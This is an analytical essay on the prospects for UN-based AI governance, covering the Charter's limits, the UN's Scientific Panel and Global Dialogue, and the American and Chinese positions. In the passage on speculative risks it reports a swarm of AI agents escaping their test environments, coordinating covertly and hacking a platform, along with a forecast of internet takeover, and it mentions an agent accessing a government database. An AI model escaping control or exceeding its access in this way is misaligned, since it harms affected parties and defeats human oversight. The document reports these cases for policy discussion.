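# The United States, China and the prospects for a UN-based AI governance regime

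## What the United Nations can require of states, and the AI bodies it has set up

A UN-based regime for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a set of international rules, or an organisation to apply them, based on the United Nations and its 193 member states. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and their development. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, and the two governments are rivals. The American government rejects global governance of AI, while the Chinese government wants rules centred on the UN. Some other participants in the debate want a universal body, an international AI organisation open to every UN member state, whether or not the two powers join. Others think Washington and Beijing must first reach an agreement with each other.

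Each of these positions depends on what the UN can lawfully demand of a state. That is largely settled by the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, which lets the UN demand little on most subjects. By the end of 2026 the UN General Assembly had created two bodies on AI, a panel of scientists and an annual forum, neither of which has the power to regulate.

### What the Charter lets each organ do

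Every member state sits in the General Assembly. Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter allow the Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, to start studies, and to make recommendations to states or to the Security Council. These articles do not require states to follow a recommendation on AI.

The main exception is the UN's budget. Under Article 17 the Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among the members. Under Article 19 a state whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly, unless the Assembly excuses it. The Assembly can therefore require an unwilling member to help pay for an AI office, but not to open a data centre to the office's staff.

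Article 18 of the UN Charter gives each member of the General Assembly one vote, so the United States and China have the same voting weight as any other state. Decisions on "important questions", which include budgets and recommendations on international peace and security, need two-thirds of the members present and voting. Other decisions, including decisions to add categories to the two-thirds list, need a simple majority. If all 193 states voted, a resolution on AI and economic development would therefore normally pass with 97 votes, while a resolution on an important question would need 129.

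Article 2 also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council takes enforcement action. A government that disliked foreign scrutiny of its AI companies would probably invoke this clause early.

The Security Council can bind all UN members, who agree in Article 25 of the UN Charter to "accept and carry out" its decisions. This obligation covers states that opposed a decision and states that are not on the Council, but it does not extend to the Council's recommendations. The Council has fifteen members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

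Before the Council can use its strongest powers, it must determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then call for provisional measures under Article 40, or order measures short of force under Article 41, which range from cutting trade and communications to breaking off diplomatic relations. If it considers those inadequate, Article 42 permits military action. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Its wording would allow the Council to find one in an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, or in a training run that most governments thought reckless, but the obstacle would be getting such a finding through a Council vote.

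Article 27 of the Charter requires nine affirmative votes from the Security Council's fifteen members. Any nine are enough on procedural matters, but on all other matters they must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so one permanent member can defeat a resolution by voting against it even if the other fourteen are in favour. This power is known as the veto, although the Charter doesn't use the word. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is working on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI or one paragraph of Article 52, but not when it is voting on coercive measures under Articles 39 to 42. A permanent member accused of breaking an AI rule could therefore veto sanctions against itself.

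The Assembly has limited power to act when the Council is the wrong forum. Article 11 requires it to refer to the Council any question on which "action" is necessary, and Article 12 bars it from making recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks for them.

Changing these rules for AI, for instance by lifting the veto, would require amending the Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly's members and then ratification by two-thirds of all member states, including all five permanent members. Article 109 allows a general conference to review the Charter, but any changes it recommends need the same ratification. Any of the five can therefore protect its privileges by not ratifying an amendment. Amendments have been rare. The UN's notes to the Charter list changes to four articles, the last of which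 took effect in 1973. One enlarged the Council from eleven seats to fifteen, but none removed the veto.

### Four ways to create an AI body

These rules allow four legal routes to an international AI body. The routes differ in whose consent they require and whom the result binds.

| Route | Charter articles | Whose consent it needs | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary organ of the General Assembly | 22 | A majority in the Assembly; two-thirds for budgetary questions | No state, apart from its share of the UN budget |
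| Treaty organisation | None needed to found it; 102 on registration | Each state that joins | The states that join |
| Specialised agency of the UN | 57, 59, 63 | Each state that joins; then the Economic and Social Council and the Assembly, for the link to the UN | The states that join, as far as the founding agreement goes |
| Security Council mandate | 25, 29, 39–42 | Nine Council members, with no permanent member voting against | All UN members, if the Council so decides |

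The Assembly can create a subsidiary organ quickly, and no state has a veto. But Article 22 provides for such organs "for the performance of its functions", which on a subject like AI are to discuss, study and recommend. The Assembly cannot compel states on such a subject, so it cannot give an organ the power to do so. An AI inspectorate created this way could visit a laboratory only with the consent of the government concerned.

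A treaty can go much further, because its parties write the terms. They can accept inspections, give some states more votes than others, limit computing power, or agree to submit disputes to a court. They can also open membership to all states, which would make the organisation a universal body in the sense used here. They cannot bind a state that stays out. A treaty organisation does not need the UN's permission to exist. The Charter only requires UN members to register the treaty with the UN, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations prevail if the two conflict.

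A specialised agency is a treaty organisation with a formal tie to the UN. One example is the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards and runs a yearly AI summit in Geneva. Under Article 59, the UN can start negotiations among states for a new agency. Once the states have concluded their agreement, the Economic and Social Council, a 54-member UN organ that decides by majority, negotiates the terms of the agency's relationship with the UN, and the Assembly approves them. The tie brings coordination, regular reports and some standing, but no legal force against non-members. Article 57 describes agencies with responsibilities in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields". Teaching officials in poorer countries to use AI clearly fits that description, but policing dangerous training runs would fit only if "related" were read broadly.

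Only a Security Council mandate can bind states that have not agreed to it. The Council could set up an AI inspectorate as its own subsidiary organ and legally require every UN member to cooperate, including the five permanent members. But any of those five could veto the resolution, so in practice only the other 188 members could be bound over their objections. Negotiators can also combine routes, for example with a treaty whose organisation reports violations to the Council, but a permanent member could then veto enforcement.

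None of these routes lets the rest of the world bind the United States or China against its will. The choice of route still matters because it determines what other states can build while one or both hold back. They can set up an advisory body over the two countries' objections or conclude a treaty without them, but they can get nothing through the Security Council.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

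So far the UN has taken the easiest route, the Assembly resolution. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, an annex to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future, member states committed to creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325, set out the details. The Assembly's record for 26 August 2025 shows that it adopted the text without a vote.

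The resolution confines both bodies to "the non-military domain". Civilian and military AI are hard to separate in practice, as António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, conceded when he opened the forum's first session. "The same models and chips have moved into the battlefield," he said (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). The exclusion is a serious handicap for a regime on frontier AI, because rival states care about these models in large part for their military uses, which neither body may take up.

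The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General draws up a list of candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. The call drew over 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive* (2026). The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and they elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The United States and China each have two nationals on the Scientific Panel, the maximum allowed.

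The Panel's task is to assess "existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It publishes one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and shorter briefs on particular themes when it sees a need. Its co-chairs also brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution does not oblige governments or companies to give the Panel data, answer its questions or admit its members to laboratories. The Panel cannot license a model, set a limit or declare a state in breach of one.

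Funding for the UN's AI bodies is just as modest. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. Neither the United States nor China was on the list. The Panel's secretariat added that the Panel could not have done its work without these donors.

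That report, which the UN launched on 1 July 2026, took three months, one in-person meeting and more than 60 virtual ones. Its main warning is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Governments face what the Panel called an evidence dilemma, because they have only thin evidence to act on now but may be too late if they wait for more. The Panel identified specific gaps in the evidence. Developers set their own thresholds for what is too dangerous to release, with no standard evaluation or external verification. Government experts see mainly the test results that developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model at all.

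The Panel is in much the same position as those governments. It can describe the gap between what companies know and what outsiders know, but its mandate gives it no means of closing that gap. It went about as far as its non-prescriptive mandate allows by calling a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a continuing conversation among developers, governments and scientists, alongside existing forums. It did not propose a regulator. Guterres was blunter at the launch, saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the forum's second session, scheduled for May 2027 in New York (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report* page).

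That forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside other UN meetings. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups hear the Panel's report and discuss many subjects, including safe systems, human rights, open-source models and the shortage of skills and computing power in developing countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary. The resolution does not provide for participants to adopt binding rules or supervise anyone's conduct.

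The Dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and one of the co-chairs, said that more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries attended, Donmez reported. Individual speakers called for a global system of governance, but the Dialogue has no procedure by which the 170 delegations could commit their governments to such a call. The headline from China's state news agency, Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), should therefore be read as describing what speakers said.

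The roughly 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected beforehand are perhaps more telling. According to a UN release carried by EIN Presswire, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access) first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking suggests that many member states want the UN to help them share in AI more than they want it to restrain AI. A regime on frontier AI would need their support as well as that of the United States and China.

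Tammsaar hoped that the session would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter. That is a demanding comparison, since the Charter created a Security Council with power to bind states. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, sounded less hopeful that week. She told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", and said of the UN itself, "We would never be able to build this again." *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports her remarks alongside the launch of another new body, the AI for Good Global Commission, whose 40-odd members include heads of state and executives of Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The commission works to widen access and build trust, and it has no regulatory role either.

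The next steps are still only talks, though more formal ones. The co-chairs of the 2027 session are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. In November 2026 a divided Assembly committee approved a Russian-drafted resolution supporting the two bodies, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The resolution was due before the full Assembly in December, and would be a recommendation even if adopted.

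### How much of frontier AI lies in two countries

States have equal votes in the Assembly, but AI development is concentrated in two of the UN's 193 members, the United States and China. The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives figures for 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 "notable" AI models that year, institutions in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. Of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 75% was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. Together, the two countries accounted for about 88% of the models and 90% of that computing power.

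These counts are rough. A notable model need not be a frontier model, and a list of known clusters misses any that a government or company has kept secret. The compute figures also show five times as much capacity in the United States as in China. Still, the errors would have to be enormous to change the practical conclusion that a treaty on AI development would need both countries. If every other state joined, the treaty would cover 13 of the 107 notable models in the 2025 figures and a tenth of the computing power. Adding only China would raise its coverage to 48 models and a quarter of the computing power. Adding only the United States would raise it to 72 models and 85% of the computing power, but it is hard to see why Washington would accept limits on its own companies that left its main competitor free.

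Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. A treaty or a Council decision places duties on states, which must then impose them on firms through their own law. For frontier AI, that mainly means American and Chinese law.

Some other states do have leverage. The Panel pointed out that single suppliers control 80% or more of the world market at several steps in making AI chips. Two of its examples are outside the United States and China: ASML in Europe, for the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in East Asia, for the manufacture of leading-edge chips. The governments that host these firms could in principle slow a developer in either country by using export rules to withhold what it needs. But only a handful of governments have this leverage, and a majority in the General Assembly can only recommend that they use it.

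## The United States: no global governance of AI

The United States has most of the known computing power for AI, and its government does not want an international body to govern the technology. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took the same position in the Security Council the next day. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.

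Trump also gave AI a new official name, "super intelligence" or SI, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". The name covers all AI, so American officials who now speak of superintelligence do not necessarily mean a system far more capable than people, as AI researchers do.

RedState's *Trump* (2026), an admiring article on a conservative website, transcribes the AI passage of the speech at length. Trump said that whoever wins in AI "wins", that the United States leads China "by a lot", and that he would not stifle the technology's growth. He said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would watch it and "rein things in" if they had to. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence' and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that he also opposed global taxes and the idea of a global government in the same speech. His refusal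 on AI is therefore part of a wider objection to international authority.

António Guterres had asked for something milder earlier that day than the scheme Trump described. Xinhua reported that he wanted the leading AI countries to share information on new safety risks and a multilateral framework for managing those risks.

Kratsios was speaking at a meeting called by France, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within more people's reach, which would make it a matter for the Council. Kratsios did not object to discussing these risks, but said that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as quoted in Anews'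 *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026).

### Accountability to national voters

Kratsios's main argument is that each government has the right to make the rules for its own people. He told the Council that the American people's representatives would legislate for them, and called on other governments to "do the same for your people". An American who dislikes a federal AI law can vote against the politicians who passed it, but she has no comparable power over an international regulator that answers to 193 governments, many of them unelected.

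But an AI system may harm people who had no vote on the rules it was built under. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* raised this objection to one of Kratsios's speeches, questioning how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic engineered abroad with AI's help, or from a self-replicating cyberthreat. Australia's prime minister disclosed a smaller example on the day of the Council meeting, when he said an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. OpenAI is an American company, and Australians do not elect the Congress that could regulate how it trains and tests its agents. If people should have a say in the rules that affect them, Australians seem to be owed some say in how OpenAI is regulated.

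A defender of the American position could reply that Australia has its own courts and criminal law, and can press its case in Washington as an ally. A UN regulator would also be further from Australian voters than their own parliament. The argument is fairly strong for harms that a government can trace and punish afterwards, but weak for a pandemic, where punishment comes too late and the country that suffers most may have no influence in Washington.

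UN officials object that Kratsios is attacking something they have not proposed. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called it "a misrepresentation" to say that the UN was getting into the regulation of AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He said regulation stays in sovereign jurisdictions, and the mandates of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue support his account. Kratsios's word "drift" suggests he might reply that a forum for discussion may turn into something stronger, but it could not bind the United States without American consent. Concern for sovereignty is a good reason for Washington to read a treaty carefully before signing it, but a much weaker reason to fear a two-day conference.

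The administration sometimes objects to the laws other governments pass for their own people. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, attacked the European Union's technology rules for discouraging collaboration with the United States, according to Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026). The administration can criticise these rules and still accept the EU's right to pass them, but a smaller country might wonder how much room it would have to regulate American AI firms in practice.

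The argument also assumes that elected representatives will regulate AI at home where needed, yet nine days before Kratsios spoke, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, reported the post as a response to technology executives who wanted more government oversight. Voters can remove a president, but they would struggle to judge how well he had restrained laboratories whose test results they never see.

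### What regulators can know about a fast-moving technology

In February 2026 Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a yearly series of international AI meetings. There he criticised policies that focus on "safety and speculative risks", and said that forums such as the Global Dialogue maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'* reported the remarks.

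The word "speculative" reflects an argument that AI changes faster than governments can negotiate, so negotiators of an international rule would be guessing about systems that do not exist yet. A wrong guess could block useful products. It could also protect large companies from new competitors, because large companies can best afford to comply. Kratsios said that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents" and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He prefers "permissionless innovation", in which developers build without seeking approval first and the authorities use existing law against harmful uses.

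The Scientific Panel's own warning about the pace of AI lends this argument some support. A treaty that fixed a technical threshold could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

But ignorance is also a reason for caution, and some of the risks are no longer speculative. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Panel described the episode in a brief published as the Assembly opened. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei has a commercial stake in the debate, and his forecast may well be wrong.

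Kratsios replied that the American government is already dealing with such risks. He told the Council that the government tests new capabilities with the frontier laboratories, has set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, and has clarified which law enforcement tools apply to harmful uses. On this account, the people who know most about frontier AI work in American companies and agencies, and a UN office would be regulating without their first-hand knowledge.

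That is probably true today, but it is partly the result of a choice. The Panel knows little about unreleased models because no one has to tell it anything, and Guterres requested information on safety risks to narrow that gap. This lack of knowledge is therefore a much stronger argument against detailed global rules on how to build a model than for keeping safety information from an advisory panel.

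### Rivals and the American lead

Trump describes AI as a contest that one country will win. If he is right, even a rule that applies equally to everyone can hurt the country in front, which gives its rivals a reason to support it. For example, if all countries agreed to a common ceiling on the computing power used for training, American companies would probably reach it first because they have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Most members of the General Assembly have no frontier developer to protect, and each has the same single vote as the United States.

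Kratsios did not accuse any government of such a plan in the Council, but he came close to the underlying point when he said that the United States, as the leader, was already keeping the frontier safe and there was no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structures".

This fear is exaggerated when it concerns law, because the United States has a veto, but it is more plausible when it concerns pressure. American companies face courts, journalists, investors and staff who may take a UN recommendation seriously, whereas the Chinese government can decide how much public criticism its companies face. A non-binding limit might therefore slow American firms more than Chinese ones. No one has tested this for frontier AI, and the effect would depend on whether outsiders could tell that a Chinese company was exceeding the limit.

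The heads of the leading American companies seem to disagree with the government about the danger. In a September post that Boak quoted, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council at the same meeting as Kratsios. They urged international cooperation and said that no single actor should dominate AI.

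The administration would presumably answer that incumbents gain from regulation. That is a fair suspicion about any company that asks for rules, but it is hard to reconcile with the fear of losing the American lead. If safety rules protect the companies now in front, and most of those companies are American, then the rules would tend to preserve that lead. Both arguments can hold only if foreign rivals evade the rules that keep American newcomers out, so the dispute is about compliance.

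Nonzero argued that as two countries racing to develop AI near what they think is the finish line, the one in second place has a growing incentive to cripple the other's AI programme, by force if necessary. A supporter of Trump's policy could answer that a very large lead deters such an attack or makes it pointless. That depends on Chinese leaders believing that China is too far behind to catch up, and they could just as easily conclude that they must act before the gap grows.

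### Sharing practice instead of making common rules

The administration accepts some cooperation. In June 2026 a senior State Department official said the United States opposed working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks but saw "potential benefits" in collaborating with partners on some issues. Officials were still talking to allies about coordination, particularly on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

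International cooperation on AI might work like Kratsios's clearinghouses. A company or agency that learns of a software flaw passes the details to those who can fix it, and nobody has to agree on how to train a model. Governments could exchange testing methods or accident reports in the same way. They could start at once, without signing a treaty or revealing their secrets.

The last of those advantages is also the main weakness. Owners are often least willing to share the most useful information, such as a failed safety test or a new capability with military value. Governments could also exchange only what developers had chosen to show them, unless national laws first required companies to disclose more.

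An international inspectorate would face the same secrecy, though. Until states agree to let inspectors into laboratories, a voluntary exchange may deliver about as much information as a formal body could. The larger difference is that under the American approach the information would go mainly to allies, so many states in the Assembly would learn about an accident late, or from the news.

### From the 2024 resolution to the present refusal

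The United States was previously more willing to work through the UN on AI. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, it warned against using AI to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly to adopt its first resolution on AI. That December, according to the United Nations record of the session, the Biden administration made a ministerial meeting on AI a "signature event" of its month in the Council presidency, with Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, due to chair it. Kariuki, speaking for Britain there, thanked the Americans for their "international leadership" on AI governance in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

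The US position changed within weeks of Trump's return to office. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Kratsios (2026) later said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vance's speech aimed to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". In September 2025 Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised his Council speech as polite but firm notice that the UN would not dictate American policy.

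The two administrations differ less in law than in tone. The 2024 resolution was a recommendation and created no regulator. The Biden administration also acted alone to protect the American position with a "diffusion framework" that restricted AI exports and, in Kratsios's account, put partners such as India in a second tier. The Telegraph (India)'s *We reject global AI governance* reports that Kratsios reminded his Indian audience that Trump had repealed it. Both administrations wanted American companies to lead, and neither offered to subject them to international inspection.

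American officials still worry about repression, but their suspicion has shifted to regulators. In 2023, American diplomats were concerned about governments that would use AI against their own people. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that measures taken in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control".

This administration is distinctive in dismissing the safety agenda and in believing that UN discussions are themselves a hazard. A future president could quickly drop both positions and resume sponsoring resolutions. Accepting binding oversight would be a far bigger step for a president of either party, and a treaty would also need the Senate's consent.

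The United States rejects global governance of AI but sees a role for AI in international security. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), written for the Assembly's disarmament committee, it predicted that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements". This prediction concerns AI as a tool for arms control and does not commit any country to agreements limiting AI.

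The State Department announced in July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, at the end of December 2026. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but it is not binding, so leaving removes no legal duty. American funding may matter more. The United States has the largest assessed share of the UN's regular budget, so late American payments can leave the UN's AI work short of money even if the US government has made no decision about AI.

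### Pax Silica

The administration has put more effort into its own coalition, Pax Silica, which is meant to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. Helberg and representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and also signed an "AI Opportunity Partnership" with the United States that promised an approach friendly to entrepreneurs, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Sweden joined in March, and nine more parties joined at a Washington summit on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The coalition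 now has at least 18 members, including the United States.

The coalition's stated purpose is to reduce dependence on China, which does not rule out all trade with the country. Helberg defended the sale of some Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers while presenting the initiative to foreign reporters, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

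At the June summit Helberg also unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which commits its participants to closer cooperation on AI, trusted technologies and supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported a speech in which he asked governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and offered them what he called "innovation sovereignty". Many governments understand digital sovereignty as building and controlling every layer of the technology at home. According to Decode39, a geopolitical news site, Helberg had argued in an essay published two days earlier that a country which builds its own computing infrastructure and frontier models will spend enormous sums copying what others already have. In his view a country is sovereign if it can contribute to the next breakthrough, and it should buy existing technology from trusted partners.

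For a country with little computing power, the American offer may be better than anything the UN can now provide. Kratsios told his Indian audience that no country can realistically be self-contained in AI, and that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology available. The American package in New Delhi included volunteer technical experts for public services and new financing through the World Bank and two American government lenders, while the Global Dialogue has no comparable funding.

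Guterres said in New Delhi that the future of AI could not be left to "a handful of countries" or to "a few billionaires", and a country that buys American chips, models and cloud services depends on both. Helberg argues that the alternative to this dependence is an expensive copy of last year's technology. He may be right about the cost, but a change in the supplier's policy could still weaken the customer's position. India had been in the second tier of one American export scheme barely a year before it signed up to the next.

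Pax Silica is a poor replacement for global AI governance because it leaves out most of the subject. Its aims concern supply and growth, and include neither a common limit on dangerous models nor an outside check on developers. Because it was formed to reduce reliance on China, it is also an unlikely place to agree on limits with China. However, it need not compete with the UN. Japan, an American ally and founding signatory of Pax Silica, is also one of the three governments that have donated to the Scientific Panel.

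### "I don't mind guardrails"

By late September 2026, the White House was largely alone in its position on AI. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. But the administration agreed to an incident channel with China that same month, so its objection to global governance did not prevent a narrow arrangement with its main rival.

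Trump's own language softened in November, two months after he had called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy". Asked on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* whether the United States should accept AI's risks in order to stay ahead of China, he said the risks were manageable and added, "I don't mind guardrails." He was also open to working with the Democrats on safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

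Domestic politics is one possible reason for the president to sound flexible, whether or not he has changed his mind. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, in *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки за изкуствения интелект* (2026). Investors were already nervous about tighter regulation, and the Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November.

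The remark also concerned American law. Trump did not say which safeguards he would accept, and he did not withdraw anything he had told the General Assembly. A federal AI law would be consistent with Kratsios's argument, since American representatives would pass it. It could still help an international regime indirectly. If Congress required companies to test their models and report accidents, the US government would have more information to share with other governments, and its officials would have the legal power to carry out an international agreement if the country ever signed one.

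Trump also set the condition that American rules must not leave the country in "a deep second position", and claimed that China places no comparable limits on AI, The Indian Express reported. That claim is wrong as stated, because China regulates AI services at home. Taken at face value, though, the condition means that he might accept limits that also held China back. Promises from the other 191 UN members would do little to meet it.

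## China: AI rules centred on the United Nations

China's government wants states to write the main international rules for AI at the United Nations, with every country taking part. Fu Cong, its ambassador to the UN, argued for wider cooperation at the September 2026 Security Council meeting where Kratsios rejected global governance. According to the news agency dpa-AFX, Fu called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

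China's position has changed little since October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. Two years later, China submitted the same text to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025). It had added a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. In October 2026, a Chinese-hosted forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, closed with a "Xiong'an Vision" covering ten areas of global governance. For AI, it proposes a central UN role in making rules, inclusive access, open technologies and human control, according to El Destape's *El Foro de Xiong’an y la nueva gobernanza global que propone China* (2026).

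None of these documents binds any state, including China. Nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries attended the Xiong'an forum, according to *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But they included academics, business people and youth representatives, and their attendance did not commit their governments to the Vision.

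### Equal standing and access

In the 2023 Initiative, China says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The mention of social systems matters to a one-party state because it means that nobody should exclude a country for not being a democracy. Fu made the same point to the Council in December 2024, when he opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" and said a few countries should not decide how the world governs AI, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024).

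The case for equal standing is good, though limited. A country with no AI developer of its own will still have imported systems in its banks, schools and hospitals. If a few governments settle the rules, all the others have to accept rules they didn't help write. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Guterres agreed when he spoke in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

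However, giving each government one vote would represent people unequally. Dominica, with around 70,000 inhabitants, would count for as much as India, with 1.4 billion. Many of the governments that would gain influence do not answer to voters, and Kratsios made the same complaint about global regulators. A defender of the Chinese view could reply that the General Assembly has always worked this way, and that rules made by a handful of rich states would leave most of the world's people unrepresented.

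China's second theme is access. In May 2026 Ambassador Fu Cong linked AI to the UN's development goals when he addressed a group of states that cooperate on AI skills and infrastructure (Fu, *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026). Two months later Xi told a conference in Shanghai that many developing countries lack money, skilled workers and computing power, and offered 5,000 training places over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026).

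On the same day, Chinese government departments issued an action plan on AI cooperation that promises wider access to computing services and data, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). The training offer is small, at a thousand places a year for more than a hundred developing countries, but it matches what governments asked for in their submissions to the Global Dialogue.

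Open-source models may be worth more to these countries than the courses. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. Pan Jingyu, who directs a Chinese centre for AI cooperation, told Global Times that cheap and open Chinese models give poorer countries a chance to leap ahead. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if relations with the supplier worsen, whereas it could lose access to an American cloud service.

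Publishing a model's weights also creates a problem for frontier safety. A company cannot recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous, and users can strip out its safeguards. If states ever agreed to limit access to the most capable models, China would have to make an exception to the openness it now promotes.

### Technological monopoly and chip controls

Fu criticised the United States more harshly in September 2026, without naming it. According to dpa-AFX, he accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to pursue "digital hegemony" and criticised countries for forming "a petty us-versus-them clique". His description fits Pax Silica.

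The complaint stems from American export controls, which have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. In the 2023 Initiative, China opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Xi returned to the subject in Shanghai, calling on countries in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) to "jointly oppose" stretching the idea of national security too far. The Business Times' *Waico* read this as an obvious rebuttal of American policy.

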